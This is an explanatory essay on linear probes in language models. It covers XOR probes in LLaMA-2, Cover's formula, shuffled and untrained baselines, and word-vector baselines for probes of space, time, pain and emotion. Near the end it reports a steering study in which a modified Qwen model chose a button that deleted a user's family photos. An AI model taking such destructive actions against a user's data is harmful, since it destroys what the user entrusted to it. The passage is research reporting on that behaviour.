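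If linear probes can read features a and b, another linear probe can usually read "a and b" or "a or b" from the same hidden states. The new probe adds the two scores and sets a high threshold for "and" or a low one for "or". This does not work for an XOR ("a or b, but not both"), which is true when the sum is in the middle and false at both ends, so an accurate linear XOR probe needs something extra in the hidden state. Computing an XOR can be useful to a model. In the board game Othello, whether a disc belongs to the player about to move depends on the XOR of the disc's colour and whose turn it is. Marks looked for pairs of features with no such connection.

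Rohin Shah, who had worked on a Google DeepMind paper about finding truth in language models without labels, suggested that models in that setting represent XORs linearly even when they have no obvious need for them. Marks considered the idea "absolutely bonkers" and ran the experiments to disprove it, but ended up agreeing with Shah.

### Alice, Bob and the city statements

Marks tested LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from Meta with 13 billion weights, on 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and 1,500 negated ones. Marks added the prefix "Alice:" to half of the statements and their negations, and "Bob:" to the rest. Each statement had three features: whether it began with "Alice", whether it contained "not", and whether it was true. The XOR of two features is true when exactly one of them is present, so the XOR of the first two is true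 for "Alice: The city of Bangkok is in Thailand" and false for "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela".

Marks recorded the layer 14 hidden state, a list of 5,120 numbers, at the full stop ending each statement. Marks then trained logistic regression probes on 80% of the statements and tested them on the other 20%. These linear probes recovered the XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in every case Marks tried.

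The baseline for decoding the XOR is 75%, rather than the usual 50% for a label with two values. A probe that outputs "yes" whenever at least one of the two features is present is wrong only when both are present. With the four combinations equally common, it scores 75% using only information about the two individual features.

In a second experiment, Marks took the hidden state of each negated statement and subtracted the average for all negated statements, then did the same for the unnegated ones. A linear probe can then no longer tell the two sets apart, but it could still decode the XOR of "Alice" and "not" and the XOR of "not" and truth.

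Shah pointed out that a model might have a use for XORs with "not", since negation reverses whether a statement is true. A third experiment avoids this objection. Marks let a language model generate random text, then added "true" or "false" and finally "banana" or "shed". A model has no obvious reason to compute whether exactly one of "true" and "banana" is present, but a linear probe decoded this too.

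Other attempts, reported in comments on the post, were less successful. One reader used an internal model and put "Alice" or "Bob" in front of each of 100,000 Amazon reviews. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment scored above 90%, but the XOR probe reached only 75% at the best layer. The reader had low confidence in this result. Another group tried the much smaller Pythia-70m and exceeded 75% only at the last layer of one training snapshot. One commenter wondered whether Marks's result depended on short and uniform texts, which would fit the weaker result on product reviews than on statements about cities. These results suggest at least that XORs of arbitrary features are not decodable in every model and dataset.

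### Counting the labels a linear probe can fit

A formula that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the number of labellings a flat border can separate. Take N points in d dimensions and give each point one of two labels, which can be done in 2^N ways. The points must be in general position, meaning that no three are on one line, no four on one plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. If the border can have an offset, the number of separable labellings is

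C(N, d) = 2 · [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

The four corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), have N = 4 and d = 2, so

C(4, 2) = 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14

Of the 16 possible labellings, a line can separate all except XOR and its opposite, which group diagonally opposite corners together. Moving the corners can make XOR separable, but another pair of labellings then becomes inseparable, because the formula gives 14 separable labellings for any four points in general position on a plane.

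A third coordinate solves the problem. If it is the product of the first two, the corners become (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), and

C(4, 3) = 2 · (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16

Every labelling is now separable. The third coordinate alone gives the XOR, since it is −1 when the first two coordinates differ and 1 when they match.

The formula gives all 2^N labellings once d is at least N − 1. Marks trained on about 2,400 statements, and each hidden state has 5,120 numbers. If the hidden states are in general position, a linear probe can therefore fit every possible labelling of the training statements perfectly, whether it is truth, an XOR or a series of coin tosses. For larger datasets, the share of labellings that are separable equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. At 5,120 dimensions, the share is still about 99% for 10,000 points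 and falls to one half at 10,242.

Perfect accuracy on the training statements would therefore be uninformative. Marks's accuracies come from held-out statements, where a probe that had only fitted random labels would be right about half the time. Cover's formula shows how freely the probe could fit labels to the training statements, but not why the XOR generalised to new ones. The control tasks used with ELMo would not have revealed a problem either, because they check for memorised labels, and an XOR follows a rule that applies to new examples.

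Marks worried that if a model represents the XOR of any two features it represents, it must also represent XORs of those XORs, so that N features would turn into about 2^N. One commenter used a theorem by Forster to show that the number of XORs that can be decodable at once is limited. For a flat boundary to separate each XOR of n features that occur in every combination, the hidden state needs at least 2^(n/2) dimensions. With 5,120 dimensions, n can be at most 24. A large language model very probably represents more than 24 features, so its XORs cannot all be perfectly decodable.

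### Why a slight interaction is enough

The XOR probe generalised to new statements, so the four groups of statements must differ in a systematic way. Write m₀₀ for the average hidden state when both features are absent, m₁₀ and m₀₁ when only the first or only the second is present, and m₁₁ when both are. Suppose that each feature adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, whatever the value of the other. The four averages then form a parallelogram:

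m₀₀ + m₁₁ = m₁₀ + m₀₁

The score s of any linear probe satisfies the same equation, s(m₀₀) + s(m₁₁) = s(m₁₀) + s(m₀₁). An XOR probe would need to score m₁₀ and m₀₁ above its threshold and m₀₀ and m₁₁ below it, which would make the sums unequal. So no linear probe can classify all four averages correctly.

The equation fails when one feature changes the effect of the other. If "not" shifts the hidden state in a slightly different direction after "Alice" than after "Bob", the fourth average moves off the parallelogram's plane, and a flat boundary can separate the XOR. Even a small shift is enough if statements within a group vary less than that in the same direction. One commenter, Hoagy, proposed this explanation for Marks's results. Features share attention heads and neurons, so computing one interferes with computing another, and a probe with thousands of dimensions can pick up the interference.

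### Cross-condition generalisation

If probes can decode arbitrary XORs, researchers need a way to distinguish them from features that structure the hidden states more strongly. One option is to measure cross-condition generalisation by training a probe in one condition and testing its accuracy in another. Bernardi and colleagues introduced this measure in a 2020 study of recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex of monkeys. They used it to test whether groups of neurons encode a variable in an abstract form, one that stays the same when other variables change.

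A small example shows how it works. Let a and b each be +1 or −1, and let the hidden state be

h = (a, b, 0.3ab)

The product ab is 1 when a and b match and −1 when they differ, so decoding ab is the same as decoding their XOR. On data that contains all four combinations, a linear probe can read a from the first number and ab from the third, both with 100% accuracy. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to each number, the probe for ab is still right about 99.9% of the time, even though the third number accounts for only 4% of the variance in the hidden states before the noise is added.

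Now train a probe for a using only examples with b = +1. A difference-of-means probe takes the average hidden state for each label and uses the difference between the two as its weights. The averages are (1, 1, 0.3) and (−1, 1, −0.3), so the weights are

w = (2, 0, 0.6)

and the border, halfway between the averages, is at a score of zero. The score for any hidden state is 2a + 0.18ab.

A probe for ab trained on the same examples is identical, because ab = a whenever b = +1. The two labels come apart only when b = −1:

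| a | b | ab | Hidden state | Score | Predicted label | Correct for a? | Correct for ab? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 0.3) | 2.18 | +1 | yes | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | (−1, 1, −0.3) | −2.18 | −1 | yes | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | (1, −1, −0.3) | 1.82 | +1 | yes | no |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | (−1, −1, 0.3) | −1.82 | −1 | yes | no |

In the new condition, the probe scores 100% for a and 0% for ab. The hidden states vary much more along a than along ab. Pooled accuracy did not distinguish the two labels, and only the test across conditions detects this difference.

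The outcome depends on the size of the third number. If it is s·ab instead of 0.3ab, the score when b = −1 is 2a(1 − s²). At s = 1 the score is always zero, so the probe is no better than chance. If Llama represented XORs as strongly as ordinary features, a probe trained where some unrelated feature is constant should therefore fail when that feature changes. Marks was puzzled because linear probes often generalise reasonably well in practice. Shah replied in the comments that the XORs may be weaker, in which case the ordinary feature outweighs them, as in the table.

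Marks's own data mostly support Shah's reply. The first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, separated statements by whether they contained "not", and the third separated them by whether they contained "Alice". The XOR of the two began to appear only at the sixth component. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked well on Bob's. A probe trained on unnegated statements did less well on negated ones, so truth apparently interacts much more strongly with negation than with the speaker's name.

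A cross-condition score depends on which condition the researcher holds fixed. In the example, a generalises perfectly from b = +1 to b = −1. But if the training data contain only cases where a and b match, and the test data only cases where they differ, the probe fails. The training averages are (1, 1, 0.3) and (−1, −1, 0.3), so the weights are (2, 2, 0) and every test example scores zero. The probe cannot distinguish a from b because they were always equal in training. The method also would not distinguish the rotated bands in the ring of hues from the original bands, because the rotated bands could generalise from dark patches to light ones just as well.

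Neuroscientists are still studying how a neural code can keep variables apart and still allow generalisation. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, recorded hippocampal neurons in people who were chasing virtual prey with a joystick and dealing with a predator. The neurons' responses mixed information about the positions of the player, prey and predator with information about where the player was looking. In the example, a larger *s* makes *ab* easier to separate from noise but makes a probe for *a* less reliable in a new condition.

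### Shuffling the weights

The XORs may have nothing to do with Llama's training. A network passes its input through dozens of layers of sums and nonlinear functions, which might produce nearly every simple combination of features by chance. To test this, Marks shuffled the numbers in each table of weights in a copy of LLaMA-2-13B along the table's last dimension, then trained the probes again. Shuffling destroys what the network has learned. Marks preferred it to drawing new random weights because it preserves many of the weights' statistical properties, such as their typical size.

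Linear probes could still decode "Alice" and "not" from the shuffled network, which is unsurprising, since each word still enters the network as the same vector every time. But the probes could not decode the XOR of the two with accuracy above the 75% baseline, and they could not decode truth at all.

The probe for truth scored below 50%, and one commenter asked how a classifier could be worse than guessing. Marks attributed the low score to the small dataset. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true and five false. If the random split puts four true and two false ones in the training set, the probe may learn that statements about India are usually true. The test set then contains one true statement and three false ones, so that rule is usually wrong there. Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs to check that such low scores did not occur in a larger dataset.

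The shuffled network is a baseline, like the untrained networks used with ELMo and with digit recognition. "Alice" and "not" also get high scores in the shuffled copy, so their scores in Llama are no evidence that training had any effect on those labels. The XOR gets a low score in the shuffled copy, so the architecture and the general statistics of the weights are not enough to make it decodable, and training somehow did. This does not show that Llama computes the XOR for a purpose, because training could also produce it as a side effect of learning something else.

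### Can random networks represent XORs?

The result for the shuffled copy does not hold for all random networks. Fabien Roger gave ten randomly initialised networks lists of +1s and −1s as input. The XORs of features were not decodable if each feature appeared only once in the input, but became decodable if the input contained many copies of each feature. Roger noted that features in language models are often redundant, though perhaps not redundant enough for this.

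In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove a related result for a single layer with random weights, where each neuron takes a weighted sum of on/off inputs and replaces negative results with zero. If only a few inputs are on at a time and the layer has enough neurons, then for every pair of inputs, a linear function of the layer's outputs gives their AND to within an error ε. The number of neurons required grows with 1/ε² and only very slowly with the number of inputs.

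The reason is easiest to see if all weights are +1 or −1. For two inputs a and b, which are now 0 or 1, there are four kinds of neuron:

| a | b | Weights (+1, +1) | Weights (+1, −1) | Weights (−1, +1) | Weights (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the outputs of the second and third kinds of neuron from the output of the first, then halving the result, gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, which is a AND b. Adding the outputs of the second and third kinds gives a XOR b. A wide random layer has many neurons of each kind for any pair of inputs. The other inputs add noise, but averaging over many neurons reduces it.

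Hänni and colleagues proved this for one layer that receives its inputs directly. In the shuffled Llama, information about "Alice" and "not" has to pass through many layers of random attention to reach the full stop, and little of the interaction between the two may remain. The shuffled model's result is therefore consistent with the theorem, but the theorem limits how far that result generalises, because a wider random network, or one with more redundant features, might well have passed the XOR test.

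Hänni and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "linearly represented". In the weak sense, a flat boundary separates the examples with the feature from those without it, however narrow the gap. In the strong sense, some linear function gives a value within ε of 1 for every input with the feature and within ε of 0 for every input without it. A further layer can compute the AND of two features that are represented in the strong sense, but if the features are merely separable, the gap may be so small that no single further layer can make their AND separable. A probe's accuracy shows only that a feature is represented in the weak sense, so even a perfect XOR probe does not show that later layers could do much with the XOR.

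### By-product or general-purpose computation?

The explanations for Marks's result differ in whether a trained model gains anything from the XORs. Marks gave the most weight to one in which it does not. A model computes many useful features, and some of them may correlate with "a and b" more than with a or b alone. A probe can add up these weak signals and subtract them from the signals for a and b, since

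a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b)

when a and b are 0 or 1. This fits the shuffled network, which computes nothing useful and so has no such features to combine. Marks was not fully satisfied with it, because near-perfect accuracy would require either a great many such features or a few with very little noise, and neither seems likely for "true" and "banana".

Gwern, another commenter, suggested that the XORs are useful as a group, though not individually. A language model's early layers run before the model has established what the text requires, so it might help to compute many combinations of features in advance and have later layers use the few that are relevant. Gwern predicted, among other things, that the XORs should become rarer in models trained to be sparse, and that deleting them should make a model worse at learning from examples in its prompt. A different commenter thought that training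 favours hidden states from which many different labels are easy to read. If so, a network with shuffled weights is a poor test, because its weights in their shuffled arrangement were never trained to produce such hidden states.

A later experiment supports the idea of a by-product. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network on the AND of every pair among 100 on/off inputs, with three inputs on at a time. The network had only 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs, so the pairs had to share neurons. Newgas found that every neuron contributed to every output. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in no apparent pattern. For any pair of inputs, this again produces four kinds of neuron, and a suitable weighted combination of them gives AND, XOR or any other function of the two inputs, even though training rewarded only AND.

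This also offers an answer to Marks's puzzle about generalisation. Newgas calculates that a probe reading a single input from the four kinds of neuron needs total weights of 4, −4, 8/3 and −8/3, while a probe reading the XOR needs 20/3, 20/3 and −40/3, with one kind left out. Researchers usually train probes with a penalty on large weights, so a probe that could use either will tend to use the single input and keep working when the other input changes. With one common penalty, on the absolute size of the weights, this tendency can reverse for some settings. Newgas's calculation is for a toy network and uses approximations that ignore the influence of the other inputs. Nobody has yet traced the same arrangement of neurons in Llama.

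The by-product explanations seem more likely than a general store of XORs, because the XOR accounts for little of the variance in Llama's hidden states and a truth probe carried over well from Alice to Bob. But the commenters' explanations are compatible, and some XORs, such as those with "not", may be useful while the rest are incidental. Marks read the hidden states but did not edit them, so the experiments cannot settle whether Llama uses any of the XORs the probes recovered.

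### A recent untrained baseline

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) use untrained networks as a baseline in experiments on whether a language model can detect tampering with its hidden states. They gave OLMo 3 32B, a language model with public training snapshots, nine numbered sentences and added the same vector to the hidden state of every word fragment in one of them. The model had to say which sentence had been altered, and a linear probe had to predict this from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Guessing would give 11.1% accuracy in both cases.

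In the main setting, the added vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe scored 98.3% at decoding the location, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe's score had risen only slightly, to 99.1%, but the model's had reached 89.6%.

On the untrained network, the same probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when the labels were shuffled, so the 37.2% is not an artefact of fitting the probe. Even with random weights, some information about the location reaches the end of the prompt from the altered sentence. Training raised the score to 98.3%.

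Rubin and colleagues then removed the instructions and the question to check whether the signal depended on them, and tested three networks with different random weights. With a vector eight times the typical length, a probe identified the altered sentence 31.5% of the time directly after the list and 21.5% of the time after another 256 tokens. On unaltered text, the scores were 11.5% and 10.9%. They conclude that a model which reports the location correctly may be using an easily read trace, and need not have any broader access to its own computation. They could not measure how training changes this trace without the question, because the probe scored unexpectedly high on unaltered text in the trained model and they could not explain why.

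## Places, dates and emotions in language models, compared with static word vectors

Testing a probe on an untrained network shows how much of its score comes from the architecture, but not whether a trained language model has learned more than simple word association. Much older programs, Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText, already captured such associations by giving each word a static vector, learned from the words that occur near it in a large body of text. If a probe can read a label from these vectors, its success on a language model is weak evidence that the model has learned anything more about that label.

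Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made this comparison for four labels that other researchers had decoded from language models: where a place is, when a person died, whether a sentence describes pain, and which emotion a story conveys.

### What the original studies decoded

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama 2 models, along with four other sets of names and headlines. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each name and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or the year of death. The probe was a ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

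‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A is a hidden state, Y holds the true coordinates or years, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The probes did well, and nonlinear ones did hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as evidence against the view that language models learn only a huge collection of superficial statistics, and concluded that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

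According to *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their evidence included stories about each emotion, written under a prompt that banned the emotion word and its synonyms. They inferred that the model represents the concept and not just the word, and that these representations influence its output. They call these representations "functional emotions" and do not claim that Claude feels anything.

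Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for representations of pain in 25 open-weight models. They wrote 200 sentences. Half described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and the other half were controls that described related things, such as fear or a harmless bodily sensation. One version of the set used a fixed template and another used free wording. They subtracted the average hidden state for the controls from the average for pain, then removed the main directions in which the controls varied. This gave a single direction, and a sentence's score is how far its hidden state lies along it. They concluded that the models represent pain separately from fear and general negativity, but left open whether the models feel pain.

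### R² and AUC

The scores for places and dates are values of R², which compares a probe's squared errors with those of always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. Suppose three places lie at latitudes 0°, 30° and 60°, and a probe predicts 10°, 30° and 50°. Its squared errors add up to 200. Guessing the average, 30°, every time would give a total of 1,800, so R² is 1 − 200/1,800 = 0.89. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative score.

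For pain and emotion, the measure is AUC, the ranking measure that Mehrafarin and Konstas used, where chance is 0.5. If two pain sentences score 3 and 5 and two controls score 2 and 4, the pain sentence scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

### Replacing hidden states with word vectors

Barenholtz kept Gurnee and Tegmark's split of names into training and test sets, but replaced each hidden state with the average of the name's word vectors. "Los Angeles" becomes the midpoint between the vectors for "Los" and "Angeles", whatever the surrounding text. For pain, Barenholtz applied the original method to the original sentences, representing each sentence by the average of its word vectors. The ranges below cover GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, and the published results for language models.

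| Label | Measure | Static word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places | R² | 0.50–0.59 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Year of death | R² | 0.42–0.57 | 0.79–0.84 |
| Pain, free wording | AUC | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| Pain, fixed template | AUC | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
| Twelve emotions | AUC | 0.84–0.88 | no score on the same stories |

(The first version of the paper reported higher values. MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, an announcement of that version, gives an R² of 0.71 to 0.87. Barenholtz has since removed the analysis of 272 cities from the paper.)

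Word vectors therefore account for much of each result, but the language models do better in every direct comparison. Barenholtz checked whether Llama does better on names only because it can handle words that it splits into fragments. Averaging Llama's input vectors for all of a name's fragments gave an R² of only 0.52 to 0.60, about the same as static vectors, so most of the improvement must come from what the model's layers do with the name.

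In an earlier, smaller study, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard trained probes to locate 3,527 cities from Word2Vec vectors and from the hidden states of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They measured how much lower each probe's error was than that of a control probe trained on shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, the error was 50% lower for Word2Vec, 56% lower for the larger BERT and 36% lower for GPT-2. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec had the largest reduction, at 67%. All of these probes did much better than the control, so a comparison with shuffled labels alone would have suggested that every model had learned some geography. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models encode only limited geographic information. Gurnee and Tegmark think this was probably because the largest model in that study had only 345 million weights, and the much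 higher scores of Llama 2 support that explanation.

### How word vectors come to contain a map

Barenholtz looked for words with vectors similar to those of place names in different parts of the world. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue". Names of southern places were closer to "madagascar" and "dengue". Closeness to an individual word correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, although none of these words refers to a coordinate.

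Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how such associations can produce a smooth map or timeline. Let P_i be the frequency of word i and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j occur near each other. Their association is roughly

M_ij = log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

which is positive for words that occur together more often than chance. Programs like Word2Vec learn vectors whose inner products approximate M, where the inner product of two vectors comes from multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

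Suppose that the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. In the simplest case, M_ij = cos(θ_i − θ_j), where θ_i is month i's angle on a circle representing the year. The dot products of the vectors (cos θ_i, sin θ_i) equal M_ij exactly, by the same identity as in the ring of hues. Co-occurrence alone is therefore enough to arrange the months in a ring. Real associations fall off differently, which adds faster waves with smaller amplitudes. Historical years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve. A linear probe can add up the waves to approximate the year. If it uses the r largest components, its squared error falls roughly as 1/r for a timeline and as 1/√r for a map.

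Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word vectors and in large language models. The ring of months remained even when they deleted all co-occurrences between months, because many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", also vary with the season. They also cite evidence that language models use circular arrangements for arithmetic on days and months, so a model may still use a structure that comes from word statistics.

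### The right country or the right order

A probe can predict the coordinates of places with a high R² just by identifying their countries, so a high R² is weak evidence that the model has a map. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves. For example, a hidden state might have one number per country, which is 1 for the country a place belongs to and 0 for the rest. A probe could give each number weights equal to the coordinates of that country's centre, and so place every town at the centre of its country. The coordinates would then come from the probe's weights, because the hidden state would record only which country the place is in.

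Barenholtz calculated that a probe predicting each place from the average coordinates of its true country would get an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama's 0.88. Predicting year of death from the century alone gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding, mostly because a century is short compared with the overall spread of dates. Years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 100/√12, or about 29 years, while the standard deviation across all the figures is in the hundreds. Less than 1% of the variance lies within centuries, so R² hardly depends on whether a probe gets the order within a century right.

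To measure ordering separately, Barenholtz subtracted each group's average from both the predictions and the true values, then calculated the correlation r between the results. An r of 1 means the predictions track the differences within a group perfectly, and 0 means they do not track them at all.

| Representation | R², latitude | r within countries, latitude | R², year of death | r within centuries |
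|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| True country or century | 0.96 | – | 1.00 | – |

Llama is much better than GloVe at putting a place in the right country and somewhat better at ordering places within it. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, which discards the order within countries, R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. No representation orders people within a century to any useful degree.

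The low correlations understate what the hidden states contain. Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything that a linear function of the country label could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. R² fell to almost zero, but the correlation within countries rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe mostly had to fit the large differences between countries, which probably made it fit the small differences within them less well. Removing the part that static vectors could also predict lowered the new correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama's hidden states therefore contain some information about local geography that a linear map from averaged word vectors does not predict.

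### Vectors for Wikipedia entities

Averaging word vectors is a crude way to represent a name. The average for "Carl Sagan" reflects every other Carl in the text, and no static method can use a sentence to tell which person a shared name refers to. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which learns a separate static vector for each Wikipedia entry as well as for each word. The comparisons with Wikipedia2Vec use only names that have an entry vector.

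| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² for places and come within 0.02 of Llama's for year of death, a difference too small to be reliable. This shows that fixed associations can support nearly all of the probe's performance once someone has supplied the right referent. But the comparison favours the entity vectors, as Barenholtz points out. A language model has to infer the referent from the name, and the entity vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the datasets. Despite the matching R² for places, Pythia is typically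 more precise, with a median error less than half that of the entity vectors. This is possible because R² depends heavily on the largest errors and the median does not.

### Holding out countries, continents and periods

If a probe has only learned a location for each country, it should fail on a country that was missing from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Chance is 0.5. In the largest Llama model, leaving out the country raised this share from 0.07 to 0.16, which is still far better than chance. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence for a real map, because the model might instead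 have a hierarchy of regions that do not follow national borders.

When Barenholtz held out whole continents from training, every representation did worse than guessing the average of the held-out coordinates. For latitude and longitude, R² was −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama, −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe, and −0.03 and −0.68 for the entity vectors. With a random split, Llama scored 0.89 on both. These failures count against the idea that a linear probe extracts a ready-made world map from Llama. They are weaker evidence that Llama has no map at all, because the test also requires extrapolation. A probe trained without the Americas must predict longitudes further west than almost any in its training data, and the median error there was over 140 degrees for GloVe, Word2Vec, Pythia and Llama.

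Barenholtz also divided the historical figures into five periods and tested the probe on each period after training it on the other four. In this test the language models did do better, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, compared with −0.11 for GloVe, −0.16 for Word2Vec and −0.27 for the entity vectors. The most informative period is 1600 to 1814, because the training data include dates on both sides of it. A probe that had only memorised a date for each century would predict the average of its training years, which is more than two centuries too early. Llama's median error for this period was 97 years and GloVe's was 183. Llama's hidden states apparently encode some ordering of the centuries, and word vectors encode it less accurately. A random split would not have shown this difference, because the entity vectors nearly equalled Llama when the training data included every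 period.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and stores each place as a mixture of the nearest ones, rather than organising places by country or on a grid of coordinates. Nobody in this exchange has tested this directly. It would fit both the probes' good scores on regions included in their training data and their bad scores on continents left out of it.

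### Pain sentences and who is being harmed

Averaged word vectors can separate sentences about pain from sentences about sunlight or taxes, which is unsurprising because the sentences contain different words. Tagliabue and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and included controls for fear and other negative emotions. Their pain direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a fear direction and 0.21 with a negative-emotion direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

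But they had built the pain direction by subtracting an average that included the fear sentences, which by itself pushes the pain and fear directions apart. When they measured all directions from neutral sentences instead, in a revision of their paper, the similarities rose to 0.58 for fear and 0.77 for negative emotion. Barenholtz found the same pattern in word vectors, with values of 0.54 to 0.61 for fear and 0.71 to 0.76 for negative emotion. The language models did better than the word vectors on another control, a set of intensely positive experiences. The pain directions in every language model separated pain from these experiences, while the word vectors reached an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.71 with the freely worded sentences.

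Tagliabue and colleagues in effect replied in the third version of their paper, of October 2026, which thanks Barenholtz for inspiring their own test with static vectors. They confirmed the separation, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, but argued that a substitute for the pain axis would also have to reproduce its other properties. They had scored 420 short conversations in which a user mistreats the model, describes their own suffering, or talks about something neutral. In the language models, mistreatment of the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher than the user's suffering. In four sets of word vectors, the gap was 0.06, 0.30, 0.16 and −0.44.

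This is good evidence that the axis reflects more than vocabulary. An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it represents poorly who is doing what to whom. It is less clear that pain is what the average misses. Conversations about the user's physical pain, such as a migraine or a broken arm, scored lowest of all 21 kinds, below casual chat. Tagliabue and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the assistant insulted the user, and the gap was still 0.98 when they read the hidden state where the user was about to reply. As they acknowledge, the axis may track the position of whoever speaks next, and their tests do not settle whose state it represents.

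### Emotions without emotion words

Sofroniew and colleagues have not released their stories, so Barenholtz could not compare word vectors with Claude on the same material. The emotion test is therefore a conceptual replication, using stories that another researcher generated with the same prompt. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing.

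When an emotion word is banned from a text, the vocabulary that goes with it can still appear. One of the original examples for "desperate" describes a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and whose wife has left him. Barenholtz found that even the static vector for the emotion word, with no training on stories, gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. The result also held for Reddit comments, which were written without any ban and labelled with 27 emotions. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01.

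The stories are therefore weak evidence that Claude's representations of emotion concepts are any richer than word associations. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. These scenarios cannot be tested with averaged word vectors, and they are probably better evidence about the model itself. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) found that, at every layer, the similarities between concepts in one language model are closer to those in another language model than to those in Word2Vec or GloVe. Language models evidently share some structure that these word vectors lack.

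### Evidence from interventions

Static vectors produce no behaviour, so they cannot serve as a baseline for experiments that change a model's hidden states and observe its output. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a few such experiments. In the smallest Llama model, they found a neuron whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing its activity at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a famous work, which suggests that the model uses information about dates. As with the ring of hues, this result does not show whether the model represents that information as a continuum or as a set of categories.

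Tagliabue and colleagues have more extensive evidence, but it is harder to interpret. They added the pain direction to the hidden states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had fine-tuned to stop denying that it has internal states. The model then had to choose between two buttons. When one button deleted the user's family photos and the other did nothing, the model never chose deletion without an added direction. It chose deletion 75% of the time with the pain direction, 59% with sadness, 13% with random directions of the same length and 3% with fear.

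The direction affects the model's choices, but not as one would expect pain to. When one button offered relief with no drawback and the other did nothing, the model chose relief 56% of the time with the pain direction and 86% without it. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked which button was better and which was worse, the altered model often named the harmful one both times. They suggest that the direction may correspond to a passive response to inescapable pain, but they also consider that it may simply overload the model's decision-making. Removing the direction had no visible effect in 24 of the 25 models, but this result is not very informative because the models had shown no distress beforehand.

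## Phonemes in speech models

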